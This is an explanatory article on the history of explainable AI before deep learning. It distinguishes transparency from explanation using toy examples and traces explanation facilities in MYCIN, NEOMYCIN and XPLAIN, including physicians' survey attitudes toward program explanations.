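# Explainable AI before deep learning: early systems, terminology, and the difference between explanation and transparency

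## Asking a program for its reasons: the background

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to help people understand what AI programs do and why. A doctor may want to know why a program diagnosed one infection rather than another, and a rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change before applying again. Most work in the field today concerns neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no person chose. But researchers were already writing programs that could display reasons for their advice in the 1970s. The abbreviation XAI had appeared in print by 2004, in a paper about an Army training game.

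Writers have often treated transparency and explanation as the same idea. Transparency is access to how a system works, through its rules, its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or its steps. An explanation answers someone's question about the system's output or behaviour and is fitted to what that person needs to know. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, combined access and comprehension when he named "transparency, or understandability" as one of three marks of an expert system, beside usefulness and high performance. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, separated transparency, which covers general information about a system, such as its operation and training data, from explainability, which is the ability to describe and justify how the system arrived at a specific result.

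### A program made of rules

An expert system is a program that reasons from knowledge that human experts have written down, usually as if-then rules. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, described its two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, the general machinery that applies them. Suppose a garden centre has a very small one for potted plants:

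- Rule 1: If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then the plant has had too much water.
- Rule 2: If the plant has had too much water, then stop watering for a week.

An owner types in that the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet. The engine matches these facts against Rule 1, adds "too much water" to its list of facts, matches that against Rule 2 and prints the advice. Programmers call this forward chaining. The engine can also work backwards, starting from the goal of deciding whether to stop watering. Rule 2 reaches that conclusion, so the engine searches for a rule that could establish Rule 2's condition, finds Rule 1, and displays a question about the leaves and the soil. The logic is the same in both directions, but when the engine works backwards, the owner sees a series of questions and may well wonder what they are for.

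The program is transparent if the owner can open the knowledge base, read both rules and see how the engine applies them. A trace is the record of the steps the program took to reach a result. Here, the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, so by Rule 1 the problem is too much water, and by Rule 2 the owner should stop watering. A justification explains why an answer or a rule is reasonable, rather than how the program reached it. The justification here, which the program does not contain, is that roots take oxygen from pockets of air in the soil, standing water fills those pockets, and a week gives the pot time to dry out.

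The words "explain" and "justify" are not used consistently. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, used them as synonyms, and Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, allow that a justification could be considered a type of explanation. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, sorted the answers an expert system can give by the knowledge they need. A trace needs only the rules, while what Southwick called a deep explanation needs a causal model of the subject, which for the plant adviser would include something about roots and air. A strategic explanation gives the reason for the order of work. For example, a bigger plant adviser might check watering before pests because watering problems are more common. If the programmer expressed that only by putting the watering rules at the top of the file, the program cannot report the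 reason.

A post hoc explanation is produced after the fact for a model that wasn't built to be readable. The plant adviser hardly needs one, but suppose its two rules were sealed inside a device. A shop assistant could try various inputs, notice that the advice disappears when the soil is dry, and tell the owner that the wet soil was the reason. The assistant would be right about the device's behaviour without knowing that it contained two rules.

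### A program fitted to data

A learned model comes about differently. The programmer collects past cases and runs a fitting procedure, which searches for numbers that reproduce the known outcomes. A classifier is a learned model that sorts cases into classes. Say the garden centre has kept records on several hundred plants: the wetness of the soil on a scale from 0 to 10, the hours of light a day, and whether the plant died within a month. From these the fitting procedure produces a formula:

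score = 3 × wetness − 2 × light − 10

The classifier labels a plant "at risk" when its score is above zero. A plant with soil at 8 and four hours of light scores 24 − 8 − 10 = 6, so it gets that label.

Transparency here means being able to read the numbers 3, 2 and 10 and to find out how the fitting procedure arrived at them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) splits transparency into three levels: whether a person can take in the whole model and work through it in reasonable time, whether each part has a plain meaning, and whether we understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it ends in a single solution. The plant formula does well at all three levels, but a neural network with a million parameters, trained on the same records, would do badly at all of them, even if the garden centre published every parameter. The network would be a black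 box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot see or follow.

The trace of the formula is the sum itself. The formula is harder to justify than the rules were, because no expert had a reason for the number 3. The number reflects only that wet soil and dead plants went together in one shop's files. Lipton describes a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015) in which a model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die from pneumonia. The prediction matched the data, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that kept them alive. The meaning of a readable number can also depend on which other variables are in the model. Lipton points out that the link between vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative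 depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Post hoc explanations are most useful for the million-parameter network. The garden centre might show the owner the most similar plants in its records and what became of them, or it might fit a simpler stand-in model to the network's outputs and show the owner that. The small formula can serve as an example in place of the network, since its arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose the stand-in is the single rule "at risk if the soil is at 7 or wetter". For plants with four hours of light, the rule and the formula always agree. With eight hours of light and soil at 7, the formula gives 21 − 16 − 10 = −5, which is safe, while the rule classes the plant as at risk. Fidelity is how closely an explanation or a stand-in matches what the explained model does; if the rule and the formula agree on 90 plants out of 100,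 the rule's fidelity is 90 per cent. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since a stand-in can copy a bad model perfectly. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can read and use a model or an explanation, and the single rule is more comprehensible than the formula. The usual way to raise the rule's fidelity is to add conditions, which makes it harder to read.

### Readable programs, useful answers

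Everything in the plant adviser's program is open to its owner, but after reading both rules and the trace she still cannot find out from them how water can hurt a plant. Real users had the same problem. William Clancey joined the team behind the medical program MYCIN in 1975 and soon met a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, recalled knowing what all the words meant without seeing why the rule was correct. The rule left out the fact that the drug discolours growing teeth. Southwick summarised the problem as "shallow rules give shallow explanations". Traces were useful mostly to the people who built the systems. Gilbert, in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that edited traces helped with debugging but were of limited value to most users.

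A model's size can also make it hard to understand. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, count decision rules and decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no tests) as interpretable by design. Lipton denied that any type of model is readable by nature, and argued that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton seems to be right, since two rules are readable because there are so few of them. But the owner's trouble with the plant adviser had nothing to do with size.

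An explanation can also be useful without making the system transparent. Suppose the owner of the at-risk plant learns that with seven hours of light instead of four, the label would have been "safe". This is correct (24 − 14 − 10 = 0, which is not above zero), and it gives her something to do. But it doesn't reveal the formula or its numbers, and one could get the same sort of answer from a network of any size. Lipton observed that people, too, give useful reasons for their decisions without revealing how their brains work. The answer describes only the classifier, however, and the records may not show whether moving the pot would save the plant.

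An explanation can be useful without being accurate. Clancey's example is the old advice to medical students to think of bacteria as "eating glucose". Biologists have discredited this account, but it still helps students remember that low sugar in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Some designers of expert systems deliberately used reconstructive explanations, which are built separately from the program's own steps and may differ from them. People do something similar when they solve a problem haltingly and later describe the solution as an orderly series of steps. A reconstructive explanation can be far easier to follow, but it can also mislead. Justifications can mislead too. Mueller and colleagues give the example of assuring users that a system is based on input from the country's best physicians, which may win their trust without telling them anything about the system's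 limits.

### From expert systems to deep learning

Serious work on explanation began with the expert systems of the 1970s. Historians of the field disagree about when interest declined. Confalonieri and colleagues put the decline after the mid-1980s. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) places the fall of expert systems in the 1990s and attributes it to the difficulty of encoding experts' knowledge, much of which was unspoken. Mueller and colleagues describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s and support the label with a count of papers per year, but they counted only papers they had found themselves.

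Research continued through those years in separate communities that did not share a vocabulary: military simulation, case-based reasoning (solving a new problem by using a similar old one), recommender systems such as those that suggest films, credit scoring, and machine learning. To collect studies of explanation in systems that give advice for *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) also had to search for "justification" and "argumentation", and for half a dozen names for the systems.

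From about 2012, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, overtook older methods on tasks such as recognising images, but its models were black boxes. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2016 to 2021. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) traces a framework called Explainable Expert Systems, published in 1991, to an earlier DARPA programme. Chari and colleagues avoid the abbreviation XAI because the newer programme has led readers to associate it with DARPA.

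### Four questions for every system

Systems this different are hard to compare on their own terms, but four questions help: what people could inspect, what explanation the user received, whether that explanation had to match the computation, and how the researchers tested it.

The answers depend a good deal on who is asking and why. An engineer may be able to inspect rules that a customer never sees. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter of their 1984 book on MYCIN, Buchanan and Shortliffe gave five overlapping reasons for wanting a system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These purposes require different degrees of fidelity to what the program did. Someone looking for a faulty rule needs the steps the program actually took, and a tidied-up account would mislead them, though a student may learn more from it. An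 explanation can persuade people whether or not it is true, which is a good reason to ask what a given test of explanations measured.

Few studies focused on testing explanations. In their final set of 217 studies, Nunes and Jannach classed 22 as evaluations or comparisons of explanations and 190 as proposing a technique or describing a tool. Some of the 190 may well have included a trial, but it is clear enough that more effort went into building explanations than testing them. Researchers who did run tests also had to choose what to measure, since users can like an explanation or follow the advice without understanding it. Southwick proposed a demanding measure, which was whether the user could act on a system's conclusion or refute it. The plant adviser's trace does poorly by that standard because it gives the owner no grounds for doubting the advice. If she knew that roots need air, she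 might remember that her plant is a pitcher plant, which grows in bogs, and keep watering it.

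## MYCIN: a medical program whose rules could all be read

MYCIN advised doctors on serious infections. A doctor at a terminal answered questions about a patient, and the program listed the bacteria most likely to be responsible and the drugs to use against them. Physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University began the project in 1972 and eventually wrote several hundred if-then rules for it. A user could read any rule in English and find out which rules the program had used for a given patient and why others had failed. Even with this much transparency, people who worked closely with the program often could not get the explanations they wanted.

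### From RULE to WHY and HOW

Explanation was an early goal of the project but not its main concern. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Buchanan and Shortliffe could not recall when anyone had first suggested it. It began as a debugging command, RULE, which Shortliffe added to print the rule the program was working on. Since MYCIN displayed a question only when a rule needed the answer, typing RULE after a question showed which rule had prompted it. The rule was printed in the programming language LISP, and at the weekly meetings the group agreed that an English version would also be useful to doctors.

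Translating the rules into English was fairly simple because MYCIN's developers built every rule from a stock of 60 components, and each component had an English template with blanks in it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives the example of Rule 009, whose LISP form ends with `CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800`. In English, the rule is that if an organism is gram-negative (one of two results of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The program generated this text from the rule itself, so the explanation changed whenever the rule did, whereas a separately written description could have gone out of date.

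A 1973 essay by Gorry, a researcher at MIT, pushed the Stanford group to take explanation further. Gorry's team had a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which weighs the probabilities and values of possible outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought the method suited only small, well-defined choices. He argued that for experts to use and improve a medical program, it had to give its reasons in terms a physician could understand and identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that the expert could correct them. MYCIN's RULE command, which showed one rule at a time, did not meet that standard. Gorry was thinking mainly of the experts who would build such programs, but the Stanford group assumed that doctors who only used them would want the same thing.

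Randall Davis, who joined the project around this time, was building TEIRESIAS, a program to help medical experts add and correct rules without a programmer. An expert who disagreed with MYCIN's advice first had to find the rule at fault, so Davis replaced the RULE command with two others, WHY and HOW. WHY showed what larger goal a question served, and a user could repeat it to move up to the main goal of the consultation. HOW moved down, showing how the program had settled a point or would settle it.

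### Question 15, step by step

MYCIN worked backwards, as the plant adviser does when it starts from the decision about watering. Any unknown fact that a rule depended on became a new goal, which might have rules of its own. If a fact had no rules, such as the result of a stain, MYCIN displayed a question. As it ran, it stored every goal in a record called the history tree, along with the questions displayed, the rules tried and the reason for any rule's failure.

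In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN's top goal is to identify an organism grown from a patient's blood. Rule 009 has failed, and MYCIN is trying Rule 003, which requires the organism's category (a broader class). Rule 037 can supply the category, but only if MYCIN has established whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule can determine that, so MYCIN asks about it in question 15.

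If the doctor types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN prints the goal, which is to find the category, and then Rule 037, with its conditions sorted into those already settled and the one still open:

- Settled: the organism is gram-negative, shaped like a rod, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen).
- Open: the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.
- Conclusion: strong evidence (0.8) that the category is Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

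Typing WHY a second time moves the explanation up one goal. The category matters because Rule 003 uses it. Under that rule, if the sample came from a normally sterile site and the organism matches members of the category in the way it grows in air, there is strong evidence (0.9) for each of those members. Every line of the printout is numbered, and the doctor can type HOW with a line's number to go back down the chain of reasoning. HOW 1.3, about oxygen, returns Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). HOW 1.1, about the stain, returns "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

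The decimals are certainty factors, which run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). A rule's factor measures how strongly to believe its conclusion if its conditions are certain. When they are not, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by that of its least certain condition. Here the condition that the organism is facultative has a factor of only 0.8. If the doctor replies that the infection began outside hospital, and everything else is certain, Rule 037 supports Enterobacteriaceae at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The WHY printout shows only the rule's factor, and the doctor has to use HOW to find the condition's.

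These answers had high fidelity because they came from the rules the program ran and the record of how it ran them. Their one weak point was that they also relied on hand-written facts about the inference engine. Scott and colleagues built these facts into small routines called "specialists", each of which answered one type of question, rather than making MYCIN read the engine's code. If a programmer had altered the engine without updating the specialists, the explanations would have been wrong.

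After a session, the doctor could also type questions in ordinary English. The program looked for keywords in a dictionary of about 1,400 words and compared the question with about 50 patterns, which worked acceptably because the vocabulary of infectious disease is so specific. It could also answer questions about things that had not happened. A doctor who asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus would learn that only Rule 033 could have concluded streptococcus, and that the rule required a round organism when this one was a rod. In seminars in 1979 and 1980, the group collected MYCIN's poor answers and found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up earlier. MYCIN always treated WHY as roughly "which rule needs this fact, and what does that rule conclude?"

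### Teaching students from the same rules

Buchanan and Shortliffe gave five reasons for wanting explanations. Of these, the WHY and HOW commands served debugging best, because a person looking for a faulty rule usually knows what the rules mean. Clancey's educational program GUIDON took medical students through MYCIN's cases and used the rules as teaching material, on the theory that students could learn from whatever the experts had written down. Clancey was surprised by how little the explanation commands could do for a student.

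One of his examples concerns meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. Suppose a student types WHY three times. The first answer is that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. The second is that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The third is Rule 543:

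- If the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,
- then the organisms responsible may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The student has now seen every step from the question to the organisms, but probably still wants to know what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Asking WHY again will not help, because it leads further up, towards the choice of treatment. The explanation leaves out that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Clancey called knowledge that justifies a rule support knowledge. The certainty factors needed justifying too. In causal rules like this one, they generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement of how important it was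 to allow for the organism when choosing drugs, so the 0.4 is not a probability.

The tetracycline rule, which had puzzled Clancey when he joined the project, has the same gap. It applies to patients under 8, and Clancey filled in the steps behind it:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bones (chelation) → discoloured teeth → an undesirable change to the body → do not give the drug

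The reasoning starts with chemistry but ends with a social fact, that people don't want permanently blackened teeth. MYCIN contains none of this reasoning. The rule works without it, but a doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, the teeth matter less. Clancey gives another case, which MYCIN's rules could not handle at all. A form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*, which people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley, appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among patients who had not travelled, because freak winds had carried the fungus there. A human expert could work this out from knowing how the disease spreads, but MYCIN's rules did not include that knowledge.

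There is no obvious place to stop adding the missing steps to a rule. The tetracycline chain could be expanded down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought most people would be satisfied once they heard about the teeth, because that connects the rule to something they already understand. He also found that physicians very often could not justify rules they believed and followed. They did not consciously go through the missing steps each time, since the background stays the same from patient to patient and nobody needs to review it in ordinary cases.

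How much detail to give therefore depends on the listener. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that tried to allow for this. Their example is a chain of causes leading from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones, in which each concept has a number for its complexity. The user enters a level of expertise from 1 to 10, and the program mentions the concepts whose complexity is between that level and two points above it. At level 3, it explains that the gland raises the calcium in the blood, which causes stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program widens the range by two points and adds the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A user at level 7 who asks how the gland affects bone gets the cell biology. The idea is sensible, but it required a causal chain that MYCIN's rules did not contain, and a person had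 to choose all the numbers.

Clancey also wrote a small program that supplied support for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. He restated each rule's evidence as a step in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and leaves the patient more open to infection. The reader still had to know that the organism lives in the mouth and can travel through the blood from the lungs to the brain. Most rules gave evidence for only one step of the story.

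### Why this question first?

Students also had to learn how to conduct a diagnosis, including what to find out first. The order of MYCIN's questions depended partly on how its authors had arranged the conditions inside each rule.

Rule 535, the alcoholism rule, has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition is there to stop MYCIN from displaying a question about a child's drinking, not as medical evidence. In the English printout it looks just like the others, so a student could easily conclude that being an adult makes this kind of meningitis more likely. The rule's author ordered the earlier conditions from the general to the particular, so MYCIN establishes whether the patient has meningitis before it establishes whether the meningitis is bacterial.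 Clancey called a plan of this sort strategic knowledge. It relies on structural knowledge of how the subject is organised, for example that bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis and that some of its causes are common and others unusual. MYCIN recorded very little of this. According to Clancey, its knowledge base did not explicitly state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and a rule's number depended on when somebody had entered it. It asked about alcohol before steroids because the alcohol rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. An earlier version of Clancey's paper, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), described rule order as "fixed, but completely arbitrary". When a student wanted to know why one question came before another, the true reason was often just the order in which the rules had been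 entered.

MYCIN failed to explain its questions for two different reasons. The rule's author had a good reason for the order of the conditions but did not write it down, and a better system could have recorded it. The order of the rules had no medical reason behind it. Any medical reason an explanation program gave for it would have been false, even though it would have pleased the student more than the truth did.

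The missing reasons also made the rules hard to change. Anyone could read the rules, but when Clancey's group reorganised them, it needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the various conditions were for.

### NEOMYCIN

Davis had already tried writing strategy down as metarules, which are rules about using other rules. One metarule for pelvic abscesses recommends, with a certainty of 0.4, trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. This metarule applies the principle of considering common causes first but doesn't state it, so a student would need to see many more examples before guessing it.

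Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge base as a new program, NEOMYCIN, in which the general principles were explicit and separate from the medical knowledge. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes the program's 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding, and 74 metarules for carrying them out, none of which mentions medicine. For example, a metarule might direct the program to find out about any feature that characterises the latest finding. A separate store of medical facts records that severity is such a feature of headache.

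When NEOMYCIN displays a question about how severe a patient's headache is, WHY produces both parts of the explanation: the current task is to characterise the information just received, and severity is a characterising feature of headache. Further WHYs move up through the tasks, to considering recent findings thoroughly and then to identifying the main problem. A user can also request the abstract version, which states the principle without mentioning the headache. Later questions in the same consultation, about fever and the results of an old biopsy, both belong to the task of testing a hypothesis. Their printed reasons differ because fever is strongly associated with infection, while the biopsy result only makes tuberculosis more likely.

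When a user asks WHY, MYCIN cites a medical rule, while NEOMYCIN cites the metarule that led it to its current action. The explanation still matches the computation because the metarules run the consultation. Hasling and colleagues found that this was true only when the metarules controlled every action. Some actions were still hidden in ordinary program code, and NEOMYCIN could not explain those properly. To make the explanations accurate, the group rewrote two of the hidden functions, one for obtaining new data and one for applying rules, as tasks and metarules.

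NEOMYCIN made real progress on the problem of order but did not remove it, because some of its metarules also ran in an order that the program could not explain. Clancey noted, for example, that the order favored related diseases at the same level over more specific ones, which was itself an unstated strategy. Any further rules written to govern the metarules would need an order too. Trials of NEOMYCIN showed, as Hasling and colleagues had expected, that people had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy. Clancey also looked for support knowledge in several AI programs of the period, including NEOMYCIN, and found it in none, although William Swartout was by then recording such justifications while a program was under construction.

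Clancey had first thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. Ten years later, in his 1993 notes, he called it a design rationale, an account of why the builders preferred this version of a rule to the last one, given the problems they had met in using it. People can produce any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change, and having an argument for a rule does not prove it right. For example, the age limit in the tetracycline rule is 7 in the 1993 notes and 8 in the earlier paper. The chain from chelation to black teeth explains why there is a limit for young children, but it supports either number equally well, so somebody still had to choose one.

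Clancey also regretted having written "What Mycin Knows" on his printout of the rules in the 1970s. He now thought the label should have described them as the group's representations of what three particular doctors knew. If the rules are a model that certain people made, a student needs to learn who made it, where it misleads and how doctors settle disagreements about it. He wrote that if he could do it again, he would give MYCIN to the medical students before building GUIDON, and challenge them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and explain why. It is a pity that nobody ran this exercise, because it would have tested whether students understood the program well enough to know when not to believe it.

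### What physicians asked for

Two more of the five reasons for wanting explanations were acceptance and persuasion. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do with a program's advice. Buchanan and Shortliffe argued that doctors therefore had to understand the reasons for the advice and sometimes needed persuading. In 1980, Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* used a questionnaire to ask doctors whether they wanted explanations.

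They had replies from 146 physicians. (Buchanan and Shortliffe, citing the survey in their own chapter, put the number at 200.) Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford and filled in the form beforehand. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nearly half of all the respondents had no experience with computers. One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things that a consultation program should do or be, which the physicians rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Explanation came first:

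| A consultation program should … | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable, and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate the way physicians think | 0.64 |
| never make a mistake in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

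Ratings on this part of the questionnaire did not differ much between surgeons and other specialists, or between doctors who had used computers and those who hadn't. This consistency is good evidence that these physicians thought a program should be able to explain itself.

The survey is weaker evidence for Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its accuracy was impressive. No physician had to choose between an accurate program and one that explained itself. The two statements about mistakes contain the word "never", so a physician who disagreed with them may only have meant that perfection is too much to expect of anyone. The questionnaire also gave no examples of explanations. Some physicians may have had in mind a list of rules like MYCIN's, and others the sort of reasons a colleague would give, so we cannot tell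 from the rating of 1.42 whether WHY and HOW would have satisfied them.

The survey's respondents may also not represent physicians in general. Teach and Shortliffe conceded in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, because almost everyone in the sample had ties to a university. Yet in their recommendations on the next page, they saw no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. The footnote seems more reliable, because more than half of the sample had signed up for a course on medical computing, and fewer than half of the other doctors had returned the form. Watching what doctors did with MYCIN's advice, with and without the explanations, would have been a better test, but the program never went into routine clinical use.

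## XPLAIN and REX: must an explanation follow the program's own steps?

MYCIN could print every rule it had used without explaining why the rules made sense. William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built XPLAIN, which recorded the process of writing a program and used that record to supply the missing reasons. Michael Wick and William Thompson built REX, which worked out the reasons afterwards from separate knowledge. They accepted that the explanation might then differ from what the program had done.

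### The digitalis adviser

The drug digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. It is difficult to prescribe because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one, the signs of poisoning are subtle, and some patients are much more sensitive than others. In the 1970s Gorry, whose essay had influenced the MYCIN group, worked with two colleagues at MIT on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. This program lowered the dose for patients with conditions thought to make them more sensitive, and adjusted it again after the doctor entered how the patient was responding.

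Swartout gave this program its first explanations by translating its code into English. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reprints the output for a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid. The program had added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions", set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to the reasons for reduction. Three of these four steps are bookkeeping. A doctor would mainly want to know that the dose was about to fall by a third, but would have to infer this from the 0.67. The output gives no medical reason for the reduction. Swartout compared such programs to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

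In the spring of 1979, Swartout held some informal trials to find out what people wanted to ask. Medical students and fellows ran the adviser and put their questions aloud to Swartout, who answered them and taped the conversations. The transcripts suggested three kinds of question:

- **How did the program do that?** One person wanted to know how it calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, which was lower than expected.
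- **Why is that a sensible thing to do?** Another wondered why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.
- **What does this question mean?** The program displayed "Is the renal function stable?" for a patient whose kidneys were working abnormally but no worse than before, and the user wasn't sure whether that counted as stable.

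A translation of the code is enough to answer questions about method. Explaining whether a step is sensible requires medical knowledge that the code doesn't contain, and answering questions about meaning requires some model of how the user understands a word. Swartout made no formal analysis and did not report how often each kind of question came up, so we can't tell from the trials which kind matters most. But the trials are a better guide to what people wanted than a log of typed commands would have been, because the subjects could ask a person anything, while a MYCIN user who typed WHY always received the same sort of answer.

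### Keeping a record of how the program was written

The adviser's programmers knew why low potassium called for a smaller dose, but they left the reason out because the program ran well without it. Swartout solved this by having a second program write the adviser and store the reasons as it went. This automatic programmer, XPLAIN's Writer, drew on two separate bodies of knowledge.

The first was the domain model, which held facts about the subject, mainly causes and effects. Several of these facts concerned automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Too little potassium in the blood serum, too much calcium or too much digitalis increases automaticity, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The model did not include what a doctor should do about any of this. Swartout likened it to what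 medical students learn in class in their first two years, before they learn procedures by watching experienced doctors.

The procedures were in the domain principles. The one for avoiding an overdose had three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Domain rationale:** find any condition that causes a dangerous change which too much of the drug would also cause.
- **Prototype method:** if the patient has the condition, reduce the dose; otherwise leave it as it is.

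Neither potassium nor digitalis appears in this principle. The Writer began with the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. It then chose the principle with the matching goal and searched the domain model for conditions that fitted the rationale. Low potassium and high calcium both fitted because, like digitalis, they can lead to fibrillation through increased automaticity. For each match, the Writer filled in the blanks of the method, producing steps such as "if serum potassium is low, reduce the dose of digitalis". It kept dividing each step until it reached built-in operations such as multiplication. XPLAIN stored the resulting tree of goals, called the refinement structure, together with the facts that had matched.

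When the finished adviser displays its question about serum potassium, a doctor can type "why?". XPLAIN moves up the tree from the current step to the goal it serves and retrieves the facts that the Writer matched. It then prints that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, and that it therefore reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor types "why?" again at the next question, about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer based on the similarity to potassium, because it keeps track of what it has already explained.

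The Writer also had to combine the steps it produced. A patient might have both low potassium and high calcium, and the principle did not specify whether to reduce the dose once or twice. Another principle allowed both reductions if having both conditions was worse than having one and neither condition caused the other. If one did cause the other, the adviser would be counting one problem twice. The principle also required the adviser to multiply rather than subtract, so the dose could never become negative. In one of Swartout's examples, the constant for high calcium is 0.8, which lowers a dose of 0.25 to 0.20. If the constant for low potassium were also 0.8, a patient with both conditions would get 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16.

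These checks exposed a mistake in the old adviser, which had treated myxedema as a sensitivity. Myxedema did not combine with the other sensitivities as the principle required, and when Swartout went back to the medical literature, he found that it slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. It belonged in the part of the program that calculated how fast the drug leaves. The old adviser's printout described its steps accurately but gave a reader little help in spotting the error, whereas writing down the reason for each step forced somebody to check it.

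### What XPLAIN could and could not justify

The running adviser compares the potassium level with a threshold and multiplies the dose by a number. It never uses the fact about automaticity, so XPLAIN's answer goes beyond the program's own steps. But the Writer had used that fact to create the step that the answer explains. If a developer corrected the domain model and ran the Writer again, the adviser and its explanations would change together, as MYCIN's rules and their English versions did.

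XPLAIN let developers mark steps as interesting only to programmers, and it omitted those steps from explanations for doctors. Without this filter, an answer about one sign of poisoning included that the adviser recorded 1 if the sign was present and 0 if it was absent. With the filter, the doctor learned only that digitalis can cause the sign and that the sign points strongly to digitalis poisoning. The shorter explanation is still true, but someone has to judge correctly what doctors care about. Swartout had treated the Writer's checks on combining conditions as a matter for programmers, so XPLAIN could not explain them. He later conceded that whether two conditions make each other worse is clearly a medical question.

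XPLAIN's justifications were also fairly shallow. It could report that low potassium increases automaticity, but its model did not include the reason. When the Writer needed a number, such as the 0.8 for calcium, it prompted the developer for one, so XPLAIN could not explain why the number was 0.8, just as MYCIN could not explain why its tetracycline rule used 7 and not 8.

XPLAIN also could not explain how much a recommendation mattered. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the adviser recommends no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 mg. A doctor who followed this exactly would wake the patient at 2 a.m. The body clears digitalis slowly, so a few hours either way make little difference, but a doctor who didn't know that could not learn it from the program.

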